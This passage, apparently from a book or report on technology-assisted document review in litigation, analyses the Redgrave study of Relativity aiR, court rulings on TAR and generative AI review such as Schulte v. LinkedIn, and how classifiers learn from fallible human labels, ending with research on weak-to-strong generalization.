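After the blind review, Reiss went back to 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive but aiR had marked responsive. This time he could see the model's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved six more to borderline.

Keeling presents the ten changes as responsive documents that the AI helped an expert find. If so, the expert had originally found only 73 of at least 83 responsive documents, or 88%, which is about the recall that aiR achieved when measured against the expert's original judgments. Adding the ten to the gold standard would put aiR's recall at 74/83, or 89%. The managed review's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten its reviewers had marked responsive.

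The corrected figures would favour aiR, however, because only documents that aiR had marked responsive could be added to the gold standard. Reiss did not re-examine the 64 documents that he and aiR both considered responsive, or the nine that only he had marked responsive. Cameron notes that it is therefore unknown whether reading the model's reasoning could have led him to change a responsive label.

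Cameron's main objection is that Reiss's change of mind doesn't show the model was right, because its explanations could have persuaded him even if they were wrong. A fluent explanation with quotations can make a weak case look strong, and no second expert judged the ten documents independently.

Reiss might also have changed some decisions without the AI's help. When Virginia's records archivist reread emails from a former governor's administration that he had classified earlier, his two readings overlapped by only 60% to 81%. Grossman rejudged ten doubtful documents from the 2009 TREC exercise and reversed herself on three. Reiss did not reread a comparison group of documents without the model's reasons, so some of the ten changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

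A better test would give the expert a mixture of agreements and disagreements to reread, and show the model's reasons for only a random half. It could also include reasons for the wrong answer. A second expert, working blind, would then judge every document on which the first changed his mind. Cameron proposes part of this design, testing in both directions with an independent expert above the first.

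The evidence does not establish Cameron's further claim that the study showed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, "happening in real conditions". Reiss stood by his original decision on 135 of the 151 documents, and some or all of the 16 changes he made may have been improvements.

### Who has the last word

Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis, written with Jeremy Pickens, starts from a difference between the two sides of the Redgrave study. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if a first-pass reviewer had marked it responsive. On the aiR side, the model's label was final. They call the first kind of production filtered and the second unfiltered, and they compare the two tools on each:

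| Recall by the expert's standard | Filtered: reviewers have the last word | Unfiltered: the tool has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 59.5% | 88% |
| RAL | 64% | 97.2% |

The Redgrave study compared aiR's 88% with RAL's 64%, taking one figure from each column. Cormack and Grossman conclude that aiR is comparable but not superior to RAL, regardless of how the production works.

The filtered result is the stronger evidence against the claim that generative AI outperforms TAR. The reviewers rejected about 20 of the 64 responsive documents that aiR had found in the sample, and no ranking could have brought a filtered production above 64%. Keeling and colleagues argued in 2020 that people should check what software selects. In this case, such a check would have removed almost a third of the responsive documents aiR had found.

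But RAL's reviewers read 34,409 documents to reach its 64%, while aiR's filtered production would have required them to read only the 10,000 or so that the model had marked. At 31 documents an hour, that would have taken about 330 hours. Adding Mangum's 18 hours brings the total to less than a third of the 1,123 hours that the managed review took.

The unfiltered comparison is less fair to aiR. RAL's 97.2% recall assumes that the party produces all 34,409 documents above the cut-off, three quarters of the collection. Precision would be around 9%, and picking the same number of documents at random would reach 76% recall. Cormack and Grossman concede that this approach would probably be disproportionate, though the reason they give is the cost of the review. Their gain curves allow a better comparison. For the same number of documents produced, RAL and aiR found about the same number of responsive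 ones, within sampling error.

The Redgrave lawyers would accept part of this criticism. Their working paper says that the 64% reflects the reviewers, the vendor's quality checks and the calibration process together, and is "not a property of the algorithm in isolation". But the headline of a Redgrave announcement that Robinson cites said that generative AI outperforms TAR. The study shows that one AI workflow found more of what one expert wanted than one managed review did, but not that a language model is better at finding responsive documents than a classifier that counts words.

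### The AI against simpler software

To test this, Cormack and Grossman ran their own methods on the same documents. In the filtered comparison, simulated CAL reached the same recall as RAL with less reading and did better than both Relativity tools at every point on the gain curve.

For unfiltered production, Cormack and Grossman used S-CAL, the version of CAL that needs labels for only a sample of the documents. They trained it on 2,000 labels from Cimplifi's reviewers, none for documents in Reiss's sample. In 20 trials, S-CAL roughly matched aiR, whether or not borderline documents counted as responsive. Cormack and Grossman add that S-CAL eventually reaches 100% recall and aiR never does. This advantage is small, since any complete ranking reaches 100% recall if the party produces enough of the ranked documents.

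Many of the reviewers' disagreements with Reiss were probably scattered mistakes, which largely cancel out when a classifier learns from 2,000 labels. If the reviewers had consistently understood the request differently from him, S-CAL, which was trained on their labels, should have learned their version and given low ranks to many of the documents he considered responsive. Instead, it found about as many of those documents as aiR did.

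One result in the reanalysis favours aiR more than Cormack and Grossman's conclusion suggests. When borderline documents were not counted as responsive, aiR agreed with the expert, Reiss, more closely than any other method did. Their overlap was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for S-CAL and 0.32 for the reviewers, though with only 73 responsive documents, the lead over S-CAL could be chance. Counting the borderline documents as responsive, which aiR needed to reach 88% recall, lowered its overlap to 0.28, the lowest of the four figures.

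Cormack and Grossman object that a team using aiR has no principled way to choose between these two settings. S-CAL estimates its own gain curve, so a team can see roughly what it would gain or lose by moving the cut-off. An aiR team could get some of this information by having an expert judge a random sample and scoring both settings against the expert's judgments, but it would still have only two settings to choose from.

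S-CAL's 2,000 labels take about 65 hours at the reviewers' speed, compared with Mangum's 18 hours of prompt writing. Contract reviewers charge much less than a law firm partner, so the costs may be similar.

### The dispute over richness

The two sides also disagree about why precision was so low. The Redgrave lawyers attribute this to the collection, in which only 7.3% of documents were responsive, well below the 20% to 25% they had aimed for. Cormack and Grossman find no support for this explanation and point to the 2009 TREC legal track, where software-assisted teams achieved about 70% to 90% precision in collections with a much smaller share of responsive documents.

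The arithmetic supports Redgrave. In the sample, aiR wrongly accepted about 17% of the non-responsive documents. With the same error rate and recall, its precision would have been between 56% and 63% in a collection as rich as they had planned for. The TREC comparison also mixes the two tasks that Cormack and Grossman want to keep apart, because it compares aiR's 28.6% precision on an unfiltered production with high scores that are mostly from filtered ones. Those filtered productions came from Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo, where a person had looked at every document submitted.

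Cormack and Grossman are right, however, that if low richness lowers precision, as Redgrave argues, aiR would do even worse in collections where responsive documents are rarer.

### Interests and limits

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial or professional interest in the outcome. Redgrave advises clients on discovery, and its lawyers wrote the prompt, supervised the managed review and supplied the expert. Relativity sells aiR and advertises a 98% reduction in review hours in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, citing what it calls an independent study. Cormack and Grossman invented CAL and S-CAL, the methods that perform best in their reanalysis, and Pickens works for Elevate, a legal services company. However, Redgrave shared its data with them, and nobody could have checked the 88% and 64% comparison without it.

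Mangum and Reiss worked at the same firm, which may have mattered more than any commercial motive. Cormack and Grossman suggest that aiR's score may partly reflect how closely the prompt writer's idea of responsiveness matched the expert's. Two colleagues may well interpret a difficult legal standard the same way, while 24 contract reviewers have only the written guide and any answers to their questions. Redgrave has not published the prompts or explained how it developed them, so other researchers cannot test them with a different expert.

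The study also covers only one matter, one team of reviewers and one prompt-writing effort. Its 45,004 documents were not randomly selected from the 1.4 million in the Mallinckrodt collection. Cormack and Grossman add that the opioid lawsuits were widely publicized, so the results may not apply to less famous cases. A language model may have learned useful background from news coverage during training, which it could not do for an ordinary contract dispute.

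The cost of reviewing all 1.4 million documents is equally uncertain. At similar richness, Cormack and Grossman expect CAL or RAL to need about ten times as much human reading. Writing a prompt or training S-CAL would take no more human work than before. However, aiR would have to process every document, and Relativity declined to tell them what that would cost. Subscriptions include an allowance of AI "units", with extra charges beyond it.

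*Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) gives a rough idea of market prices. Of its 47 responses from people in the industry, 23 gave per-document prices for both generative AI review and on-site attorney review. Eighteen of the 23 put AI review in a lower price band, and none put it in a higher one. These prices can leave out the cost of human quality checks and of handling documents the software can't process, such as the 6% that Keeling and colleagues had to exclude.

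## What courts have accepted

On June 30, 2026, a federal judge in California let LinkedIn, in a lawsuit, use aiR, the tool the Redgrave lawyers studied, without requiring the company to disclose how well it worked. American judges have decided such disputes in much the same way since 2012. They ask whether a party has made a reasonable search for the documents its opponent requested, and a search can be reasonable even if a better one was available. Their rulings are therefore a good guide to which methods lawyers may use, but poor evidence of which method finds more of the requested documents.

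### The first approval

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012) was the first court decision to approve TAR, then usually called predictive coding. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Andrew Peck was a federal magistrate judge in New York, a role that often includes supervising discovery. He had recommended the method in a trade magazine four months earlier.

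Both sides accepted TAR in principle but disagreed about how to use it. Peck approved this protocol:

1. Senior lawyers for MSL label a random sample of 2,399 emails.
2. They add documents they have picked themselves, the top fifty results of several keyword searches, and about 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. Together these form the seed set, the first documents used to train the software.
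3. In seven further rounds, the lawyers label at least 500 more documents each time and the software learns from them. If its results are still unstable, the court can order more rounds.
4. The lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 documents from the discard pile to check that it holds nothing highly relevant.
5. MSL shows the plaintiffs every document it labels along the way, including the irrelevant ones, unless it is privileged.

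MSL had wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, which at $5 each would have cost $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents would rank below that cutoff. He was willing to consider the cost, but only together with the results.

The plaintiffs objected that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant documents the final sample could contain. Peck thought it was too early to set one, because a single "smoking gun" might mean retraining the software, while several relevant documents that added nothing new might not matter. Even if the final sample contained no relevant documents, a discard pile of nearly three million could still hold about 3,700 of them.

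The plaintiffs also argued that the method had to meet the reliability standard for expert evidence. Peck replied that this standard applies to what a jury hears at trial. Whether an email is admissible depends on the email and not on how someone found it. MSL therefore never had to prove scientifically that its method worked.

Peck gave five reasons for approving TAR: the parties had agreed to it, there were over three million documents to review, TAR was better than manual review or keyword searching, it was cost-effective and proportionate, and MSL's process was transparent. The district judge upheld the decision two months later.

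### How Peck used the research

Peck's third reason came from research covered in earlier sections. He wrote that statistics "clearly show" computerized searches to be at least as accurate as manual review, and he called it a myth that manual review was the gold standard, as some lawyers still believed.

The two main studies behind this were the Verizon audit and Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article. Peck quoted the audit's conclusion that the software did at least as well as the human teams "on every measure", but the audit's own figures did not fully support it. He also quoted the article's claim to have "strongly refuted" the myth, although its evidence on recall was weak. He did repeat Grossman and Cormack's warning that some forms of TAR are better than others.

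The BART study was a better fit for the point Peck used it to make, which was that keyword searches miss a lot. (Peck wrongly described the lawsuit as being about a transit accident.)

Peck also cited research in response to the plaintiffs' demand for an agreed standard of relevance, writing that perhaps only 5% of disagreement among reviewers comes from close questions. That figure came from Grossman and Cormack's study of successful appeals, so it doesn't measure how often opponents in a lawsuit would disagree. His stronger answer was that the plaintiffs would see how MSL had labelled each training document and could bring any dispute to court.

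Peck would probably have approved the protocol without these studies, because the parties had agreed to use TAR and reading three million emails was not a realistic alternative.

### A party that switched methods

Two years later, a judge who accepted the same research refused to allow TAR. In *Progressive Casualty Insurance Company v. Delaney* (2014), a ruling of the federal district court in Nevada, the insurer Progressive was in litigation with the FDIC, the federal agency that takes over failed banks. The two sides had agreed on search terms, and the court had made their agreement an order. The terms reduced 1.8 million documents to 565,000. Progressive could either produce all of these except the privileged ones, or review them first and produce only the responsive ones.

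Progressive chose to review them. Eight contract lawyers got through about 125,000 documents in a month before the company decided that finishing would take too long and cost too much. It then switched to TAR without asking the FDIC or the court. One of its lawyers labelled 3,430 documents, and the software selected 90,575 of the 565,000. Progressive estimated that these included 70.8% of the relevant documents.

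The FDIC mainly objected to Progressive using TAR on only the 565,000 documents that the search terms had returned. It had agreed to narrow the terms to spare Progressive some manual review, and said it would not have done so if it had known that software would filter the results again. The 70.8% figure also didn't account for documents that the search terms had missed. The FDIC wanted all 565,000 documents or, failing that, TAR on the full 1.8 million. Progressive refused to run TAR on the full set because it expected far more privileged documents to turn up.

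Judge Peggy Leen agreed that studies had found TAR "far more accurate" than manual review or keyword searches, and would readily have approved it if the parties had agreed on it at the start. But Progressive had abandoned a court-ordered protocol on its own, had not been open about its new method, and had not followed all the software maker's recommended practices. Leen also expected any TAR protocol to cause more disputes in a case that was already behind schedule. She ordered Progressive to produce the 565,000 documents within two weeks, except those a privilege filter caught.

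Progressive estimated that only about one in ten of those documents was relevant, compared with more than four in ten of the documents the software selected. The FDIC preferred to read six times as many documents rather than rely on Progressive's filtering.

In 2014, a judge in Tennessee let Bridgestone switch to TAR partway through a case against IBM, even though the parties had agreed on keyword searches and manual review. Bridgestone had offered to show IBM its seed set.

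### No higher standard for software

The mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale had no dispute left to settle after agreeing on a TAR protocol, but Peck wrote an opinion anyway because lawyers were following such cases closely. Under the protocol, each company would label a random control set, train its software on other documents, and compare the software's decisions with the human labels until recall and precision were high enough. The companies would also show each other their control sets, except for privileged documents.

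*Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.* (Peck, 2015) declared it settled law that a producing party may use TAR if it wants to. It also rejected holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because parties would then avoid TAR for fear that arguing about the software would cost more than the software saved.

A tax case decided the next year shows how low the standard can be. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted the contents of two backup tapes from Dynamo Holdings, and the Tax Court had allowed the company to use TAR. In an unusual arrangement, the IRS labelled the training documents itself, 1,000 random ones and 1,200 chosen ones. *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* (2016) reproduces the estimates that the company gave the IRS so that it could choose a cut-off, including these:

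| Target recall | Documents to produce | Expected to be responsive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 52,336 | 8,712 | 16.6% |
| 75% | 69,781 | 9,801 | 14.0% |
| 80% | 122,116 | 10,527 | 8.6% |
| 95% | 174,091 | 12,705 | 7.3% |

The IRS chose 95% recall and received about 43% of the collection. It found only 5,796 responsive documents among them, less than half the expected number, and asked the court to order production of more documents containing certain search terms.

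According to eDiscovery Law's *Use of Predictive Coding was "Reasonable Inquiry"* (2016), the court assumed the IRS was right that recall had been too low, but still rejected its request. The judge said the IRS's argument rested on two myths: that manual review is the gold standard and that a response to a discovery request must be perfect. The rules require only a reasonable inquiry, and the company had made one by training the software on the IRS's labels and producing the documents the software selected.

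*Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* infers from the shortfall that true recall was probably well below 95%, but the IRS may instead have become stricter by the time it read the production. In that case, it would also have counted fewer of the missing documents as responsive, and recall might have changed little. Precision was very poor either way, and the court accepted the search without deciding how complete it was.

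### Can a court force a party to use TAR?

Pauline Hyles, who worked for New York City's finance department, sued the city for discrimination after a demotion. She wanted the city to search its files with TAR, but the city preferred keywords. It said that TAR would cost more and that the two sides got along too poorly to build a seed set together. The city's salaried staff would do the review, so TAR would not have saved it much in lawyers' fees.

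In *Hyles v. City of New York* (Peck, 2016), Hyles asked the court to make the city use TAR. Peck agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better than keywords, and would have liked the city to use it, but his answer to whether a court could force it to was "a decisive 'NO.'" Other judges had refused similar requests, but in those cases the producing party had already spent over a million dollars on its search, whereas the city had spent little or nothing.

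Peck relied on a principle from The Sedona Conference that the party holding the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. The city's results only had to be reasonable and proportionate, and it did not have to use the best tool. If Hyles later showed that documents were missing, the city might have to search again. Peck added that TAR might one day become so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable.

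An American judge had already gone further in 2012. In a Delaware case about the Hooters restaurant chain, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster told both sides to use TAR or explain why they shouldn't, although neither had asked for it. The parties eventually agreed, with Laster's approval, that only the defendant would use it, because the plaintiff had too few documents for TAR to save money.

### Ireland and England

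The first known European approval of TAR came in a contested case. The Irish Bank Resolution Corporation, which had taken over the failed Anglo Irish Bank, accused Sean Quinn and others of conspiring to take €455 million in assets (Decisis, *Use of technology assisted review discharges party's discovery obligations*). This is a different case from the Irish insurance lawsuit in which Harbison and colleagues studied reviewers. The bank wanted to use TAR on about 680,000 documents. The defendants insisted that people read every document that matched the search terms (HSF Kramer, *Irish court endorses use of predictive coding for disclosure*, 2015).

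In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Ltd and Others v Quinn and Others* (Fullam, 2015), the High Court approved the bank's proposal to use TAR, with one amendment. *The Luck of the Irish…and Predictive Coding* (Eric Robinson, 2017) reports that Mr Justice Fullam held TAR to be at least as accurate as manual review in large cases and probably more accurate, which went further than the bank needed. A&L Goodbody's *Technology Assisted Review in e-Discovery Endorsed by the Irish Court of Appeal* reports that the Court of Appeal later endorsed the approval.

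An English court followed in February 2016 with *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*. Both sides wanted TAR but asked for the court's approval because it was new to English litigation, according to William Fry's *UK and Ireland align in predictive coding*. Master Matthews listed ten factors in favour and found none of any weight against, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Predictive coding in the disclosure process* recounts. The first was experience abroad, mainly *Da Silva Moore* and the Irish case. A few months later, in *Brown v. BCA Trading*, another English judge approved TAR over the objections of an opponent who wanted keyword searches.

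These approvals are not independent evidence that TAR is accurate, because the later judges cited the earlier rulings. HSF Kramer reports that Da Silva Moore was the main American decision put before the Irish court, and Matthews relied on both earlier rulings. Da Silva Moore had itself cited the Verizon audit and the 2011 article.

English procedure now encourages TAR more strongly than American procedure does. Under Practice Direction 57AD, which has governed disclosure in the business courts since 2022, parties should consider such tools and, particularly when there are more than 50,000 documents to review, explain a decision not to use them. New York City did not have to justify its choice of keywords in this way. A British commentary published by ComplexDiscovery predicted that an English court would have ordered the city to use TAR. That remains a guess, because the producing party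 in *Brown*, unlike the city, wanted to use TAR.

Early discussion between the parties matters in England too. McCann FitzGerald's *UK Computer Assisted Review Decision likely to Influence Irish Courts* draws this lesson from *Triumph Controls*, a 2018 case, and adds that such discussion can reduce the risk of later challenges.

### Generative AI in Schulte v. LinkedIn

Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accused the company of monopolizing its market and overcharging them. The two sides agreed to search the files of 19 employees. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings, combinations of keywords for selecting which of these files to review. It also said that aiR would then filter out the non-responsive documents.

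When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn replied that there was no seed or training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples of documents from each category it assigned (quoted in Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

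The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to stop LinkedIn from filtering by keyword first and to make it run aiR on all 19 employees' files. They argued that the search strings would remove responsive documents before the AI processed them. The FDIC had raised much the same objection in Nevada, but it could cite a broken agreement.

Beeler refused, and eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons. The plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow, and they had raised no concerns when they received them. Two employees' files came to about 800 gigabytes, so using aiR on everyone's would mean running it on several terabytes and paying heavily for processing, storage and human review. Beeler did order the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days, and the plaintiffs could return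 to court if the two sides couldn't agree on specific changes.

The plaintiffs also wanted figures on aiR's performance, including elusion estimates, the error rate, and the number of people checking its decisions. Beeler refused this request too, for two reasons.

The first was the wording of the order that already governed electronic discovery in the case. It required a party to disclose any plan to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. LinkedIn was using aiR for this purpose, so Beeler treated it as "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and found that LinkedIn had disclosed more than the order required. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) notes that she did not suggest generative AI needed a separate or stricter disclosure rule.

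The classification makes sense for a rule about filtering, but it puts the requesting party at a practical disadvantage. With older forms of TAR, that party could at least ask for the seed set, but aiR doesn't have one. The closest equivalent is the prompt, which LinkedIn's three answers did not include.

Beeler's second reason was that courts dislike "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how an opponent searched rather than about the facts of the case. To get such information, a party has to identify a specific deficiency in the opponent's production, not just speculate that there is one. The only figure the plaintiffs offered was the 204,444 documents, and Beeler held that a document count alone did not show that anything was missing.

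The plaintiffs never challenged the plan to let aiR make the final decisions, and the court didn't question it either, according to Peck (2026). Peck, by then a retired judge working at the law firm DLA Piper, calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* adds that the order doesn't bind any other court. Another judge could reach a different result if an opponent objected directly to letting AI make the final decisions.

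Toal and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn's sampling and validation made its use of aiR defensible. The court had not seen the sampling results, so it could not have judged whether aiR performed well. It decided only that the plaintiffs had given no good reason to examine those results.

The British Competition Appeal Tribunal was more guarded in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025, neither requiring nor banning AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery, which relies on a law firm's summary, the tribunal considered such tools acceptable when they assist human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted that language models could handle a case that complex.

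### The dispute over disclosure

A requesting party's best argument against the standard in *Schulte* is that it requires evidence the party can't get. The party must show that specific documents are missing before it may see the figures that would reveal whether any are. Only the producing party can sample the documents it excluded. The plaintiffs would have received the same production whether LinkedIn's search strings had removed a hundred responsive documents or fifty thousand. A requesting party can look for gaps indirectly, for example by checking for missing replies in an email thread, but this works only for documents that leave a trace in others.

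Disclosure has also exposed mistakes. At an early hearing in Da Silva Moore, Peck warned MSL that it would have to hand over the irrelevant training documents as well, so that the plaintiffs could see whether it had trained the software badly. In the Bridgestone case, the parties later told the judge that some seed documents labelled non-responsive were responsive. A wrong label in a training set can affect decisions on many other documents, whereas a mistake in manual review usually affects only one.

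Producing parties answer that nobody ever demanded error rates from junior lawyers reading paper files. The Tax Court made a similar point when it first allowed Dynamo Holdings to use TAR, saying that a court wouldn't tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read its documents. If only TAR users have to disclose their error rates, parties have good reason to return to manual review, where nobody measures errors. Producing parties also argue that their choice of training documents reveals legal strategy, and that irrelevant documents can expose a company to new claims. Openness doesn't always prevent disputes, since the IRS labelled Dynamo's training documents itself and still ended up back in court.

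Judges have disagreed about whether parties must share their seed sets. Some expected or required it, while a judge in Indiana found no authority to order it and only suggested that the company reconsider. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck thought the issue was becoming less important. Under continuous active learning, the starting documents matter much less, and the requesting party can check a review in other ways, such as by estimating recall at the end and sampling the discard pile. The *Schulte* plaintiffs asked for similar figures and did not get them.

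The objections to sharing a seed set are weaker for such figures. Sharing an elusion rate reveals no documents and little strategy, and LinkedIn already planned to sample aiR's decisions. Equal treatment is a good reason not to single out TAR, but a court could also achieve it by asking every party for a recall estimate, including those that use manual review. In small cases, the burden would outweigh the benefit, and the estimates could be misleading, as the managed review's own elusion test was in the Redgrave study. An elusion rate for LinkedIn's 204,444 documents would also have left out everything the search strings had removed.

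For now, a party that wants these figures has to negotiate for them before the review begins, as WilmerHale advises. In *EEOC v. Tesla*, a race discrimination case in the same federal district as *Schulte*, the parties agreed on a protocol in 2025. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, also in that district, they agreed to share their prompts, validation results and elusion rates, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). If a party filtered by keyword before using AI, its opponent could sample the documents the keywords removed.

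The parties in *Cerebras* agreed to separate rules for generative AI, whereas in *Schulte* it counted as TAR. ACEDS sees a conflict between the two cases, but the judges did not reach opposite answers to the same contested question. Parties reach agreements like the one in *Cerebras* most easily when both have large collections to search and each wants to know how the other will do it. An employee suing a company usually has few documents and little to offer in return.

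## Supervising machine judgments with fallible human labels

People label the documents that train the software, and any validation figures that the parties to a lawsuit exchange also depend on human labels. The people who label documents often disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. Even so, the software can sometimes judge documents better than the people who trained it. This depends less on how many mistakes they make than on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

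### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose a reviewer labels 2,000 documents to train a classifier for the invented request about the price of Lumen. Of these, 140 are emails that discuss the price openly, and 60 are emails that refer to it only as Project Heron. All 200 are responsive, and the other 1,800 are not. For simplicity, assume the classifier can distinguish the three groups by their words and marks a whole group responsive if the reviewer labeled more than half of its documents responsive.

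Reviewer A understands the request but is tired, and randomly misses 30% of the responsive documents and accepts 2% of the nonresponsive ones. Reviewer B is careful but has never heard of Project Heron and rejects every email that mentions it.

| | Reviewer A: scattered errors | Reviewer B: systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Open price emails accepted | 98 of 140 | 140 of 140 |
| Heron emails accepted | 42 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
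| Other documents accepted | 36 of 1,800 | 0 of 1,800 |
| Wrong labels | 96 | 60 |
| Reviewer's recall / precision | 70% / 80% | 70% / 100% |
| Classifier's recall / precision | 100% / 100% | 70% / 100% |

A makes more mistakes than B, but they are spread over all three groups, and most labels in each group are right, so a classifier trained on A's labels gets every document right. B's mistakes all involve the word "Heron", so a classifier trained on B's labels learns that "Heron" means non-responsive. More labels from B would not help, because B would reject 600 Heron emails as readily as 60.

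Scattered errors average out only when there are enough labels. If a reviewer mislabels 30% of documents at random, the chance that most labels in a group are wrong is under 2% for a group of 25, but 16% for a group of five. So a classifier can learn the wrong label for rare types of document even from a teacher like A. A classifier flexible enough to memorise its training documents would also copy A's mistakes, which is one reason for the penalty on large coefficients described earlier.

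Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this result for a class of simple learning methods. A student model inherits the teacher's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest, so a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be. In one example, teachers with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6.

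They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can show which case applies. That takes some clean labels, from a source that can be treated as correct. A team with only B's labels would see a consistent reviewer and a classifier that agrees with B on every document. Hiring more reviewers who had never heard of Heron would only make the labels look more reliable, because comparing reviewers doesn't reveal an error they all share. But if someone who knew the code name labelled a random 200 of the 2,000 documents, they would find about six Heron emails.

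### One person's labels, another person's standard

Real reviewers make both kinds of error. In *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, Webber and Pickens (2013) measured the combined effect on document classifiers. They compared classifiers trained on labels from the assessor whose view counted as authoritative with classifiers trained on other assessors' labels, and scored both against the authoritative view.

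Training on other people's labels significantly reduced the quality of yes-or-no classification but did less harm to ranking. A user would have had to read 25% further down the ranking, on average, to find as many relevant documents.

The Lumen example suggests why labeling errors affect ranking less than classification. If reviewer A missed 60% of responsive documents instead of 30%, A would accept only 40% of the Heron emails, and the classifier would reject the whole group. A ranking by share accepted would still put the Heron emails far above the other documents, of which A accepted 2%, so the order would be right even though the cut-off was wrong. With B's labels, the order would be wrong as well.

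A 25% penalty may justify paying an expert to label the training documents in a large case but not in a small one. A team that would otherwise read 40,000 documents has to read another 10,000, which takes 200 hours at 50 documents an hour. An expert could label 2,000 training documents in 40 hours. If the team would otherwise read only 4,000, the extra reading takes 20 hours of a contract lawyer's time, and the expert would cost more.

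Some evidence suggests that reviewers' errors are largely scattered. In the opioid test, S-CAL agreed slightly more closely with the expert than the reviewers who trained it did. Cormack and Grossman call this result consistent with earlier ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

A classifier can also do worse because the documents change, even if the reviewer doesn't. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) examined a privilege that protects officials' internal deliberations. The researchers trained classifiers on one attorney's labels for one official's files, then tested them on another official's files labelled by the same attorney. F1 was much lower than on the first official's files. A poor score when both the reviewer and the files change therefore doesn't show that the reviewers disagreed.

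### Reviewers who drift

Systematic errors can also develop during a review. In the Irish insurance lawsuit, barristers worked in pairs, and each barrister also read a tenth of their partner's documents so that managers could spot disagreements early. Harbison and colleagues report twelve such comparisons, in which partners agreed on 56% to 97% of documents. On the first request, one pair agreed on 89% and another on 56%, although the second pair discussed what should count as relevant.

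Other reviewers drifted too, like the one mentioned earlier who was still accepting most documents long after a colleague had run out of relevant ones. They developed their own idea of relevance, sometimes because they had wrongly learned to associate certain words or phrases with relevant documents, and kept applying it even though the correct definition was in their briefing notes. This error is more like B's than A's. In continuous active learning, the software would probably respond by looking for more documents like those the drifting reviewer had accepted.

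Comparing partners' decisions revealed the drift but didn't stop it, and the solicitors' checks described earlier settled little.

For three requests, Harbison and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no label with four grades: strongly agree that the document is relevant, agree, unsure and not relevant. They expected most disagreements to be small.

| | Request 4 | Request 6 | Request 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
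| Documents | 2,396 | 2,399 | 2,398 |
| Same grade | 1,656 | 1,586 | 1,945 |
| One grade apart | 259 | 496 | 178 |
| Two grades apart | 419 | 204 | 209 |
| Three grades apart | 62 | 113 | 66 |

Harbison and colleagues conclude that disagreement is often fundamental, since partners were at least two grades apart on 11% to 20% of documents. The scale somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Most two-grade gaps were between "agree" and "not relevant", so they could be close calls by reviewers who disliked answering "unsure". The three-grade gaps, on 3% to 5% of all documents, are better evidence of fundamental disagreement.

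The software seemed to influence the reviewers too. The commercial tool mixed low-ranked documents into the batches, and reviewers appeared more likely to lose track of what was relevant. Grossman and Cormack's tool supplied batches full of relevant documents, and reviewers seemed readier to accept doubtful ones. These observations come from a working case, not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that the mix of documents, which simulations leave out, affects people's labels.

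### Weak-to-strong generalization

AI researchers study a similar problem in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) presents this as an analogy for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. The weaker model represents the person, and the stronger model represents the future system.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the paper behind that announcement, compare three scores: the weak model's own, the strong model's after training on the weak model's labels, and the strong model's after training on correct labels. From these they calculate the performance gap recovered, for which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula:

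PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the three scores are 60%, 75% and 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A strong model that merely copied its teacher would have a PGR of zero.

Strong models consistently outperformed the weaker models that supplied their training labels. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This result required an added term in the training objective that favored GPT-4's own confident answers, even where they differed from the labels. With ordinary training, the strong models fell far short of their full abilities.

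A classifier that counts words starts with no knowledge of the subject and can improve on the labels it is trained on only by averaging out their mistakes. A large language model has learned a great deal before it is given any labels, and the labels may mainly show it which task to perform. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this. In tests on hundreds of saved versions of two model families, the improvement over the weak labels appeared fairly abruptly as the initial training on general text progressed. The paper's theoretical analysis also predicts that noise in the weak labels limits the improvement.

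Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tried to remove bad labels before training. They trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each of its answers was correct. They then trained the student only on the answers most likely to be right. These are average scores on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

| | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
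|---|---|---|---|
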